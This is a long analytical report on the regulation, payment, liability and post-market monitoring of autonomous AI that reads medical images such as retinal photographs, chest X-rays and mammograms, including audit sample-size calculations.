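Radiation rules exist to ensure that patients benefit from an exposure that carries some risk, and an X-ray that nobody evaluates has no benefit. That purpose doesn't explain why a skin photograph can go unread by a clinician but an X-ray can't. Either could show a cancer, so the distinction is odd if the aim is to protect patients from a wrong result.

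Britain's Royal College of Radiologists has generally presented AI as support for radiologists rather than a replacement. Its counterpart in Australia and New Zealand has issued a position statement specifically on autonomous AI. That college's president, John Slavotinek, said doctors remain responsible for keeping the tools safe, and the college asked members to supervise the tools closely, according to AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*.

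### Can monitoring count as human oversight?

The EU's AI Act will also require human oversight. It treats AI inside medical devices such as Vara's as high-risk, and Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The EU has deferred this requirement for medical devices until 2 August 2028. Vara presents its monitoring system, ATMON, as the oversight the Act will require.

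Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, degree of autonomy and setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to check every result from a medical device. Lawmakers did write such a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Because they did not extend that rule to medical devices, monitoring a device without checking each result could probably satisfy the Act in principle.

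It is less certain whether ATMON satisfies the requirement for human oversight. A radiologist can't reverse a wrong "normal" on a mammogram that nobody opens. ATMON is also software. If it automatically returns a site to full radiologist reading, that is a useful safeguard, but human oversight would need a named person who sees the warning signs and can intervene. Having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared mammograms would strengthen Vara's case, because people would be judging the software's actual decisions.

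No authority has yet had to rule on this, and a screening programme that starts before August 2028 will have to judge it for itself.

### Why did chest X-rays not follow in the United States?

In February 2020, the FDA held a workshop, *Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Radiological Imaging* (2020), that covered devices meant to automate the diagnostic workflow. The American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America opposed such automation in a joint letter, as Oakes (2020) reported in *Radiologists to FDA*. They wrote that "autonomously functioning AI algorithms should not be implemented at this time" and that the necessary level of safety was a long way off, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Leaders Urge Proceeding with Caution with Autonomous AI*.

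According to Ridley, their main scientific objection was that nobody had research-based criteria for ensuring that a program would work as well at one hospital as at another. Radiologists have an obvious interest in keeping the work, but the widely varying results of the later mammography studies support this objection. Such variation is a good reason to test software at each site before relying on it, but a weaker reason to rule out autonomous use everywhere.

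The profession's position has since softened a little. In January 2024, several radiology societies published a joint statement that suggested ways to assess whether a tool is suitable for autonomous use, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). The American College of Radiology remains cautious, and told the FDA in February 2026 that software should augment expert judgment, not substitute for it. It approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI this year, as The Cancer Letter's *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter* reported, and plans to use it in developing an accreditation programme for hospitals and clinics.

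The FDA has not published a decision rejecting autonomous chest X-ray software, so its reasons can only be inferred. The case it made for permitting IDx-DR would be much harder to make for a product like ChestLink.

| | Diabetic eye screening | Normal chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| What the software must rule out | One disease | Anything important on the film |
| Who would otherwise read the image | Often nobody | A radiologist |
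| Next chance to find missed disease | A repeat test in 12 months | None scheduled |
| Result of a false alarm | A specialist appointment | The reading the film would have had anyway |

The chest X-ray product does better only on the last row. It also has no fixed set of diseases for measuring sensitivity, because researchers disagree about which findings count as abnormal. A patient with a false "normal" may have come in with a cough caused by pneumonia or cancer, and waiting a year could be fatal.

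The FDA probably wouldn't reject autonomous AI solely because people already read the images. Technicians were already reading cervical smears when it let AutoPap clear some slides alone. But AutoPap looked for one disease and its precursors, women usually had repeat smears, and the laboratory had to recheck some of the other slides. Screening mammograms also look for one disease and are usually repeated, so they may have a better chance than chest X-rays of being the next images in the United States to be reported without a human reading them.

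A company could apply for a De Novo classification for software that reads chest X-rays, as IDx did for eye images. The petition the College commented on would not offer a quicker route, because it would exempt products only at sites where users can interpret the images unaided. The College suggested that, with such users, the FDA could ask for evidence that the software is accurate on its own instead of evidence that it makes radiologists more accurate. Autonomous software would need the same kind of evidence, although the College was not proposing it for that use.

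### What did the FDA change in 2026?

The FDA loosened some of its rules on medical software this year, but none of the changes lets a new kind of product diagnose from images alone.

In January the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians information or recommendations. US law exempts some of this software from device regulation if it meets four criteria. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the first is that the software must not analyse a medical image or a signal from a signal acquisition system. Programs that read retinal photographs, X-rays or ECG traces are therefore not exempt, whether or not a clinician checks their results.

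Under the revised guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on a program that summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis for the radiologist to review, according to DLA Piper (2026). A program that produces findings from the image itself is still a regulated device. Carey reported in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that Bill Lotter, a researcher at Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, expected little effect on traditional radiology AI.

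The FDA also began a pilot called TEMPO, in which it may let companies supply digital health devices before it has authorised them. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* limits the pilot to devices that support outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician, do not pose a potential for serious risk, and aim to improve outcomes in certain chronic conditions, including diabetes and depression. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten US-based manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. They must collect data on the devices' performance, and the FDA expects them to apply for authorisation eventually.

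TEMPO is not limited to generative AI, although one participant, Limbic, uses it in a service for anxiety and depression. Limbic offers therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent that a clinician oversees, according to MedTech Dive. The other three participants reported by August work on glucose monitoring, high blood pressure and mental health, and none of their products is described as reading medical images. When the FDA named the first participant in July, it said it had not yet evaluated the effectiveness of devices in the pilot for these uses (*Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026)). An eye-screening company might argue that its product belongs in diabetes care, but it would have to persuade the FDA that missing a sight-threatening disease is not a serious risk.

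On 18 August, the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that could matter more in the long run. On its page for the paper, the FDA stresses that the document is not guidance and changes no policy. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the paper suggests assessing a generative AI product on two scales: how independently it acts, from providing general information to taking action without supervision, and how much harm a wrong output could do. Products that score higher on both would need stronger evidence.

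Although IDx-DR is not generative AI, the paper's scales can be used to distinguish its role from that of DERM or ChestLink. A clinic using IDx-DR gets an instruction to refer the patient or test again in a year, which would probably count as directing action. DERM's benign label can end a patient's urgent referral, which is closer to acting alone. The paper also suggests treating a wrong answer as more serious when the user can't check it, and a family doctor can't check a retinal result.

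The FDA also asks in the paper whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports this trade. It argues that a trial tests one version of the software at one time, while monitoring continues for as long as people use the product.

Relying on monitoring looks less attractive for autonomous normal reporting, because missed disease is rare among cleared cases and hard to find. In the British silent trial of chest X-ray software, one in 400 cleared films had a clinically significant miss. At that rate, independent clinicians who reread 1,000 cleared films would expect to find two or three misses. If the miss rate doubled, they would expect five, but they would find five or more about one time in nine even if the rate had not changed. Monitoring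 could still catch a sudden failure, such as a new X-ray machine whose images the software misreads, but a hospital would need a much larger sample to notice a gradual decline.

According to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*, the design and pre-sale proposals seem to fit the FDA's existing procedures, but the agency may need new legal authority to require the proposed monitoring.

The new radiology products that the FDA is supporting still leave the final step to a radiologist. According to Reuter's *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (2026), Aidoc's report-drafting software is meant to cover more than 100 findings on chest X-rays, but its reports are preliminary. In November, the FDA gave breakthrough status to another company's drafting software, as announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

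## Why do hospitals adopt it, who pays, and who is liable?

Once the FDA has authorised an eye-screening program, any clinic can buy it, but the clinic still needs a camera, someone to operate it and an insurer willing to pay for the test. The clinic could instead send photographs from the same camera to a human reader, but with the software it doesn't have to find a reader, and the result is ready before the patient leaves.

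### What a clinic gets for its money

If the result arrives during the visit, staff can book the specialist's appointment while the patient is still there. In the Rwandan trial, immediate results raised attendance at these appointments by about 12 percentage points. AEYE Health, which sells AEYE-DS, tells clinics that its examination takes about a minute, compared with days to weeks for remote reading and weeks to months for a referral.

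The company also contrasts a completion rate below 20% for referrals with a success rate above 99% for its software. These figures measure different things, because referrals fail mostly when patients don't turn up, and the 99% apparently counts patients already in front of the camera. At Stanford, IDx-DR gave no result for over a third of such patients.

Clinics also have screening targets to meet. HEDIS, a set of measures for comparing American health plans, includes eye examinations for people with diabetes. MIPS also includes them, and it adjusts doctors' pay for quality under Medicare, the public insurance for Americans aged 65 and over and some disabled people. A test done in the clinic improves these scores immediately. But the scores depend on whether patients are examined, so a clinic can score well even if few of the patients it flags see a specialist.

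A hospital with its own specialists adopts autonomous AI mainly to save their time. At Leiden, ChestLink could save radiologists little more than an hour of reading a day even with full autonomy, which limits its value there.

### How many clinics use it?

American clinics were slow to adopt autonomous AI eye screening. A study in JAMA Ophthalmology searched for its billing code in the records of 62 healthcare organisations, covering more than 107 million patients (Sylvia, 2024, *AI imaging helps enhance early diabetic retinopathy detection and improve patient outcomes*). Fewer than 5% of the patients with diabetes had any eye imaging for retinopathy, and very few of those had the AI test (Ophthalmology Times, *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy*).

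The 5% figure must undercount eye exams, because other estimates put the share of patients examined at around half. Many patients probably saw an optometrist outside these organisations, or a doctor who examined the eye without photographing it. The finding that AI tests were rare is more reliable, because the tests were intended for primary care clinics inside these organisations.

Independent national counts for 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Use has reportedly grown quickly, but from a very small base. In Europe, ChestLink has only a handful of named users, and Vara's autonomous mode had none when the company announced its certificate. Autonomous AI therefore probably still reaches only a small share of the patients who could have it. However, skin checks in Britain and eye screening in Singapore show that a national health service can adopt software faster than thousands of separate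 American practices.

### How Medicare set a price

American doctors bill for each service with a code, and retinal photographs have several. The insurer Anthem's coverage rule, *Clinical UM Guideline*, distinguishes three of them by who interprets the image. Corcoran Consulting Group's *Ophthalmic Imaging CPT Codes and Payment Data* (2026) lists this year's national Medicare rates.

| Code | Who interprets the photographs | Medicare rate, 2026 |
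|---|---|---|
| 92227 | Clinical staff, remotely | $18.70 |
| 92228 | A physician or other qualified professional, remotely | $30.39 |
| 92229 | Software, in the clinic | $46.76 |
| 92250 | A physician, as ordinary retinal photography | $37.08 |

Each rate covers both eyes. Medicare calculates it by multiplying "relative value units" by a dollar amount called the conversion factor. The units reflect the physician's work, the practice's expenses and the cost of malpractice insurance. Code 92229 includes no physician's work, so nearly all its value comes from practice expenses, and Medicare had no established way to value software.

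The code took effect in January 2021. A committee convened by the AMA had recommended a value, but Medicare rejected it, according to Retinal Physician's *Reimbursement for Teleophthalmology for Remote Diabetic Eye Screening*. Medicare instead left the price to the regional contractors that process its claims. Three of them, including one that covers 11 states, chose $54.51, the rate that ophthalmologists had recommended. The contractor for Kentucky and Ohio set a lower rate, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medicare Carrier Underprices New AI Screening Code*.

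In 2022, Medicare replaced these local prices with a national one. According to Bruce Document Blog (2026), it set the price by matching 92229 to 92325, a code for adjusting contact lenses that also has no value assigned for physician work. This comparison does not measure what the software costs to build or what its result is worth to a patient.

Digital Diagnostics, the renamed maker of IDx-DR, celebrated the national rate as historic. The rate was $45.75 in 2023, according to Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, so it was a cut for clinics in regions that had been paid $54.51. Even so, 92229 was the only AI billing code in Manatt's analysis with a national price that year. Its slow adoption suggests that predictable payment is not enough to get clinics to use the technology.

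The payment will probably fall slightly next year. Blake (2026) reports in *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* that the conversion factor for most doctors drops from about $33.40 to $32.63 in January. The current rate corresponds to 1.40 units, so if Medicare keeps that value, it will pay about $45.68 for the test.

Medicare is also trying to adapt its separate payment system for hospital outpatient departments. In July, it proposed classifying 36 codes as "Software as a Medical Service" and moving 21 of them into temporary payment groups at close to their 2026 rates, according to Ropes & Gray's *CMS Issues Proposed Calendar Year 2027 Payment Rules* (2026). Medicare acknowledged that its systems mainly pay for material resources, while the value of these products lies in proprietary algorithms that cost little for each additional use.

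### Does Medicare pay more for software than for a doctor?

Medicare pays 54% more when software interprets the photographs than when a remote physician does. That looks like a strong reason to choose the software even where good human readers are available, though a human reader might also notice glaucoma.

The clinic has to pay the software company out of the higher payment it receives for autonomous examinations. AEYE Health estimates that a primary care practice earns about $17–18 per examination when someone elsewhere reads the photographs, and $45–55 with autonomous software. If the software fee were $20 per examination, the clinic would have about $27 left at the Medicare rate, or about $9 more than with remote reading.

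Billing rules may matter as much as the rates. According to Corcoran's table, a clinic generally can't bill for remote reading under 92227 or 92228 on the same day as an ordinary office visit. The table's partial list of restrictions for 92229, the code for autonomous software, does not include office visits. A family doctor who photographs patients during their diabetes check-ups would therefore find the software much easier to bill for. People still have questions about the rules after five years, so the AMA's coding newsletter published another explanation in May, *Coding Clarification* (2026).

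### How many examinations pay for a camera?

Suppose a clinic buys a $15,000 camera and expects it to last five years, so the camera costs $3,000 a year. Maintenance and the connection to the clinic's records system cost another $1,000. Each examination costs $20 in software fees and $5 in staff time. These prices are hypothetical, and some vendors charge a subscription instead of a fee per examination.

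Covering the annual fixed cost of 4,000 takes 184 examinations a year, because each payment of 46.76 leaves 21.76 after 25 is subtracted.

| Situation | Left from each examination | Examinations needed a year |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare's 2026 rate | $21.76 | 184 |
| Estimated 2027 rate | $20.68 | 194 |
| 2026 rate, plus $2,000 a year in quality bonuses | $21.76 | 92 |
| 2026 rate, but 36.5% of examinations give no result and earn nothing | $4.69 | 853 |

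A family doctor with 2,000 patients, 12% of them with diabetes, would have 240 people to screen. If half already see an eye doctor, 120 are left. That is too few for one doctor to cover the cost, but enough for two who share a camera.

The photograph failure rate matters far more than next year's cut in payment. The last row uses Stanford's failure rate and assumes the clinic pays the full software fee for every attempt. If the company charged only for results, the clinic would need 334 examinations. A buyer should therefore ask who pays for an examination that gives no result. A few hours of training for the camera operator may also be worth more than a cheaper camera.

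Community health centres treat many poor and uninsured patients. Medicare and Medicaid often pay these centres a fixed amount per visit, so an eye test during the visit may bring in no extra money. The centres can therefore have the weakest financial reason to buy the software, even though their patients have the most to gain from it. This may be part of why clinics serving poorer areas have been slower to adopt it.

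### Who answers for a missed diagnosis?

If a doctor reads a photograph and overlooks a haemorrhage, a court can ask whether a competent doctor would have seen it. A family doctor who orders an autonomous test can't read the photograph, so it makes little sense to blame that doctor for the software's mistake. The doctor is still responsible for choosing a suitable patient and acting on the result. A doctor who ignores a positive result, or tests a pregnant woman when the authorisation excludes pregnant patients, could be liable even if the software worked well.

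The clinic or hospital would more naturally be held responsible for failures in how it uses the software, such as an untrained operator, the wrong camera, or a positive result that nobody passed on. The maker is the obvious defendant when the software gives a wrong result from good photographs of a suitable patient.

Even then, the patient might struggle to win. IDx-DR's label gives accuracy figures that allow for some missed disease, so one missed case doesn't prove that the software was defective. The patient would have a better argument if any trained grader would have seen the damage, or if the software had become less accurate than its label stated. The maker could also argue that without the software the patient would have had no examination. That argument is much weaker if the false all-clear led the patient to cancel an appointment with an eye doctor.

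It is unclear whether any court has decided a claim over a diagnosis that software made alone, but older cases about medical devices offer some guidance. The US Supreme Court has held that federal approval blocks many state-law claims over devices that passed the FDA's strictest review, but it allowed claims over a device that the FDA had cleared as equivalent to an earlier one. The FDA cleared EyeArt and AEYE-DS by that second route, so clearance alone probably would not protect their makers from such claims.

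A new EU product liability directive may make it easier for European patients to bring claims over harm caused by clinical AI. It explicitly covers software and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients will have to prove that a product was defective and harmed them, but not that its maker was careless. Courts may presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

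### Will the makers accept liability?

The American Medical Association has wanted developers of autonomous AI to bear this risk since 2019. Its policy, reprinted in the association's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), is that developers are best placed to manage liability "arising directly from system failure or misdiagnosis", and should accept that liability in their contracts with users and carry insurance for it. Under the policy, anyone who makes doctors use an AI system, and so prevents them from reducing its risks, should be liable for the harm, but doctors should not be liable for harm from product problems they had no reason to know about.

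The AMA's position is not law, and it protects the association's own members, but it is still a reasonable way to divide the risk. The maker sets the operating point, knows how it trained the software, and can correct an error in every clinic at once, while a family doctor can do none of this.

The maker of IDx-DR has publicly taken a similar view, accepting responsibility for the software's diagnostic errors when clinics use it as directed. This doesn't cover patients outside the intended use or failures of follow-up, which may cause as much harm as wrong results. The protection also depends on the company's contract and insurance, so a hospital should check whether the company has agreed to cover the hospital's own legal costs, and up to what amount.

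Making developers liable could also change how the software behaves. Missed cases can lead to lawsuits but false alarms rarely do, so a liable company has a reason to lower the software's threshold for flagging disease, even if that sends more healthy people to specialists.

In October, responding to the FDA's August discussion paper, healthcare provider groups asked the agency to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They argued, much as the AMA does, that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their products. The request was about generative AI, which current eye-screening programs do not use. The FDA could require developers to do more testing and monitoring, but it doesn't decide who compensates an injured patient. In the United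 States, that is mostly a matter for state law and the courts.

### Patients, records and specialists

Surveys suggest that patients accept AI screening if humans keep oversight, but autonomous software removes the human from the reading itself. AMA policy asks doctors to tell patients when AI affects a medical decision, to record its use, and to let patients request a review by a licensed clinician. In a clinic with no reader, a patient who requests a review needs an appointment with a specialist. If many patients asked, the software would save little specialist time. Few may ask if they are told about the AI only in a line on a consent form, so a low number of requests would not prove that patients trust the result.

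Difficulty connecting the software to a clinic's records can stop a project. If results arrive on a separate website, staff have to copy each one into the patient's record and then order the referral, and a positive result doesn't help the patient if nobody copies it. The JAMA Ophthalmology study lists better integration, along with awareness and cost-effectiveness, among the things needed to raise screening rates.

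Radiologists' organisations asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI, whereas the American Academy of Ophthalmology campaigned for Medicare to pay more for it. Money may explain part of this difference, because autonomous chest X-ray software takes readings away from radiologists, while eye screening finds new patients who need an eye doctor. According to Ophthalmology Times, patients in the JAMA Ophthalmology study who had the AI test were more often referred for OCT scans.

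The AMA maintains billing code 92229 for autonomous analysis, but in June its delegates adopted policies that are hard to reconcile with that code. Under the policies, AI should be an assistive tool, "not an autonomous decision-maker", according to the American Medical Association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*. Diagnostic tools should work within a physician-led team and at the treating physician's direction, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

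Eye screening that a family doctor orders and acts on could arguably meet that condition. It fits less well with an older AMA policy, which requires that medical decisions generally have a "qualified human" in the loop, meaning a physician who could provide the same service without the AI. A family doctor who can't grade a retinal photograph doesn't qualify. The policy allows a few exceptions but doesn't name them. A clinic with no one trained to grade the photographs could follow the policy and still bill under the AMA's code only if eye screening were one of those exceptions.

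## What harm has been recorded, and would harm be noticed?

A patient can sue over a missed diagnosis only if somebody discovers that the software was wrong. There is little public evidence of such discoveries. The FDA has one adverse event report on record for autonomous eye-screening programs, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no published case of a patient harmed by autonomous eye, chest X-ray or mammography software. ChestLink has few users and Vara's autonomous mode is three months old, so neither has had much chance to generate reports of harm. American clinics have had autonomous eye screening for eight years, so newness does not explain why it has so few reports.

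### One report about eye screening

The FDA files these eye programs under the product code PIB. In late May 2026, its *Total Product Life Cycle* page for that code listed one report, from 2025, and no recalls. The page seems to go back only to about 2021, so it may leave out the first years of IDx-DR's use.

The report lists two codes, glaucoma and raised eye pressure, and the page does not identify the product. The software may have cleared a patient whose glaucoma was found later. In that case it worked as its maker said it would, because Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* warns that LumineticsCore does not screen for glaucoma. Alternatively, the pupil-dilating drops may have triggered acute glaucoma, as they occasionally do. Neither explanation involves missed diabetic retinopathy, the error the trials measured.

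IDx-DR must have missed retinopathy many times. It missed 25 cases among the 819 people in its trial alone. If clinics have since screened 100,000 people with it, and 5% of them had disease that needed a specialist, a sensitivity of 87% would mean about 650 missed cases. The FDA page shows no report of a missed case.

The reporting rules may be part of the reason. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). Because IDx-DR's label allows for some missed disease, its maker could decide that a single miss is not a malfunction.

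### What the reports on other AI devices contain

*From model failure to system harm* covers 266 reports in the FDA's database, dated 2015 to 2021, on machine-learning devices of every kind. Of these, 16% described actual harm and 4% a near miss. One mammography machine accounted for 184 of the reports, mostly because of mechanical faults, and only 25 reports mainly concerned an algorithm's wrong results. Mistakes in using a device caused 7% of the events but were about four times as likely to harm someone as faults in the device itself.

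In five of the 266 reports, people having a heart attack had received a "normal" heart rhythm result from a home ECG device. The device looks for irregular rhythms and can't detect a heart attack, so the maker attributed the events to user error. At least one of the five put off seeking care because of the result. A clear retinopathy result poses the same danger to someone with glaucoma, but the misunderstanding may take years to discover, compared with hours for a heart attack.

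Later searches covered more devices.

- Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found 489 reports on 36 of 691 devices, including 30 injuries and one death. The other 655 devices had none.
- Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports to a set of 823 devices. A system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor accounted for 594 of them. None of the reports fell under the eye-screening code, although the study left out products authorised through the De Novo route, as IDx-DR first was.
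- Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on products in the FDA's list of AI devices, and at least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming, according to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

These counts can't be turned into a rate of harm because nobody knows how often clinics used each device. The reports are also poor evidence. Of the 943 that Babic and colleagues studied, all lacked the location of the event and 32% lacked the date. Two were classed as deaths, but the text of neither suggested that the device was to blame. Even a clear complaint can be hard for outsiders to judge. There were 16 reports that Medtronic's heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, but the company told Reuters that it had reviewed them and found only one real miss.

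Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices by August 2024. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no problem report in the FDA's database and no European safety notice. The absence of public reports is therefore weak evidence that a device has no faults serious enough for a recall.

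Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware but 2.1% of those that were software alone. Software-only products may be safer, or a broken machine may be easier to notice than a wrong answer. Recalls were also more common among devices with no clinical study (7.8%) than among those with one (2.6%), but the gap narrowed after adjustment for other differences between the devices.

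This study could not have detected a problem with ChestLink in Lithuania. It covered only devices authorised in the United States, and Lithuania was not among the 18 European countries whose safety notices it searched. In Germany, BfArM's *Urgent Field Safety Notice for Vara by MX Healthcare GmbH* lists a 2021 warning about Vara's software. The warning can't concern the autonomous mode, which received its certificate five years later.

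### Why a missed case leaves no trace

Researchers could count the ECG errors that doctors failed to correct because they could compare the printout with a later expert reading. When autonomous software clears a patient, there is only one reading, so nothing in the record contradicts it and an ordinary clinic has no reason to check it.

Disease that the software misses may still be found later, but often too late for anyone to link it to the missed result. If an optometrist finds retinopathy three years after the software cleared a patient, they may assume the damage is new and may not know that software ever read a photograph. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* gives three general reasons why harm from devices goes unreported: staff don't link the event to the device, don't know how to report it, or work in places where people rarely report anything.

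Missed diagnoses are easier to notice when the disease progresses quickly. Babic and colleagues describe a patient whose heart scan analysis came back negative in 2019. The patient later had serious chest pain, a CT scan showed that the first result was wrong, and doctors sent the patient for urgent catheterisation. The company traced the error to one of its human analysts rather than to the algorithm.

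Sectra (2025) disclosed a fault, unrelated to AI, that could cause its mammography system to mark an examination normal without a radiologist reviewing the images. Doctors in Denmark, Norway and Sweden used the system to settle cases that needed discussion. If a doctor accidentally pressed the "Normal" button twice in quick succession, the system could also mark the next examination normal, and it would have looked the same in the list of results as any other normal mammogram.

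Some errors also cannot be detected from a single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that reports an 80% chance of disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the program was not necessarily wrong, because one in five such patients should be healthy. Finding out whether the program's estimates are too high or too low requires comparing them with outcomes across many patients, which a system that collects reports one patient at a time does not do.

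### Three devices tested on patient outcomes

A trial that follows patients and counts what happens to them can reveal harm that individual reports don't. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for such trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, although they class four of the 34 as retrospective in their own table. Twelve of the 34 had posted results. Three had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to do everyday activities. For 28, the main measure was accuracy or another indirect measure.

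The paper does not name the three devices or record which of the 1,357 are autonomous, so it is unclear whether any of the three is autonomous. This is unlikely, because the published trials of autonomous eye screening measured accuracy, completed examinations, attendance at appointments and specialists' productivity, and none compared loss of sight.

The count of 34 is probably too low. The researchers found trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed any that began after authorisation or that the summaries did not mention. But even if the true number were several times higher, more than nine in ten devices would still have no registered trial.

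Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that makers run trials of at least 2,000 people after authorisation, with patient outcomes as the main measure. That is far too few people for screening. Women in the MASAI mammography trial had fewer than two interval cancers per 1,000, so only three or four would be expected in a trial of 2,000 women. Even in MASAI, which included over 100,000 women, the difference in interval cancers between the groups could have been due to chance. Screening programmes will have to look for missed cases in routine use to find out how many the software misses.

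### Rereading a random sample

The most direct way to detect missed disease is to have a clinician reread a random sample of the cases that the software cleared. If the software misses disease in a share p of cleared cases, the chance of finding no misses in n rereads is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So a hospital that finds no misses in n rereads can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 rereads with no misses.

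If the sample does contain a miss, the hospital needs a larger one to reach the same conclusion.

| Miss rate to rule out | Rereads needed if none is a miss | If one is | If two are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 400 (British chest X-ray trial) | 1,200 | 1,900 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 5,800 (PRAIM) | 17,400 | 27,500 | 36,500 |

Good software can easily fail this test. If the true miss rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 will still contain at least one miss 78% of the time. The hospital should therefore choose the sample size in advance and allow for a few misses. If it keeps rereading until the figures look acceptable, it can no longer claim 95% confidence in the result.

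The limit also has to suit the disease. For mammograms, 1 in 1,000 is less strict than it sounds. PRAIM's software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, and radiologists found about 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women across the study. A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 among the tagged examinations would mean overlooking about 9% of those cancers.

The calculation assumes that the rereader finds everything the software missed. If the rereader finds only half, the hospital needs 6,000 clean rereads instead of 3,000. Readers may also look less carefully when they know the software has called a film normal. With chest X-rays, a hospital could avoid this by returning the sampled films unmarked to the ordinary worklist, so that the radiologist can't tell them from the films the software sent for review.

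### How much of the saving an audit uses up

The number of rereads depends on the miss rate the hospital wants to rule out and hardly at all on the hospital's size, so rereading adds proportionally far more work at small hospitals. The table assumes that software clears 20% of chest X-rays, about the share in the British trial, and that each reread takes as long as an ordinary reading.

| Chest X-rays a year | Cleared by software | Readings saved after 3,000 rereads | Net saving |
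|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | None | None |
| 20,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 63,000 | 12,600 | 9,600 | 15% |
| 200,000 | 40,000 | 37,000 | 18.5% |

The hospital with 10,000 films could reread everything the software cleared in a year and still not reach 3,000. At Leiden, where ChestLink could report 12 to 20 films a day, 3,000 rereads would cancel out the reading work saved over 150 to 250 days. A group of hospitals the size of the British trial would still avoid about three-quarters of that work if it audited once a year, but getting the same assurance every quarter would take 12,000 rereads and leave almost no reduction in work.

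An audit would use a smaller share of the saved readings in mammography, because each cleared examination saves two. At PRAIM's rates, 113,000 readings would be saved for every 100,000 women screened, and having one radiologist reread 17,400 examinations would use 15% of that saving.

Eye screening needs fewer rereads because its miss rate is higher. In the IDx-DR trial, about one in 23 of the people the software cleared had disease. At that rate, 300 rereads should find about 13 misses, and the true miss rate would then probably lie between about 2% and 7%, which is precise enough to reveal a severe decline in accuracy. In practice the audit would find fewer than 13 misses, because a reader who has only the clinic's photographs can't see the disease that the trial found with wider photographs and retinal scans. The audit would cost about $9,100 at the price Medicare pays for a physician's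 remote reading.

A single family practice may not clear 300 patients in a year. Its software vendor could combine samples from many clinics, but then good results from most of them could hide poor results from one clinic with a faulty camera or an untrained operator.

### Linking cleared patients to disease registers

A programme could also match its list of cleared patients against a cancer register or hospital records of laser treatment and eye injections. This takes little of radiologists' time and finds disease that a second reader would have missed too. For chest X-rays, the obvious check is to count how many cleared patients are diagnosed with lung cancer within a year or two.

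The raw count doesn't show how many cancers the software missed, because some were not visible when it cleared the patient. Radiologists reviewing the original images should see them mixed with images from healthy women, so that they don't know which patients later had cancer. In mammography, extra misses would also be hard to detect. At the rate in MASAI's ordinary screening group, 100,000 women would have about 176 interval cancers, and chance alone could move that number up or down by about 26. That is more than the ten or so extra misses that PRAIM's figures suggest.

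Blindness registers are less useful for checking eye software, because the early disease that IDx-DR mostly misses would take years to threaten sight, if it ever did. The patient's next screening could reveal missed disease sooner, but only for patients who return.

Any register reveals missed cancers only after a delay, by which time the hospital may be running different software. According to *From model failure to system harm*, 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received software version updates. A hospital should therefore store the version number, the camera and the software's score with every result. Otherwise it can't tell whether its current version missed those cancers.

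### Noticing a change before patients come to harm

Software can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. Babic and colleagues distinguish two causes. In covariate shift, the patients or images change, for example because a clinic buys a new camera or starts screening older people. In concept drift, the link between the image and the disease changes, as it might if a new lung infection produced shadows that used to indicate something else. The FDA's reporting system cannot record either, because neither is an adverse event. Babic and colleagues suggest that makers report every three months on significant changes to the training data and to the conditions of use.

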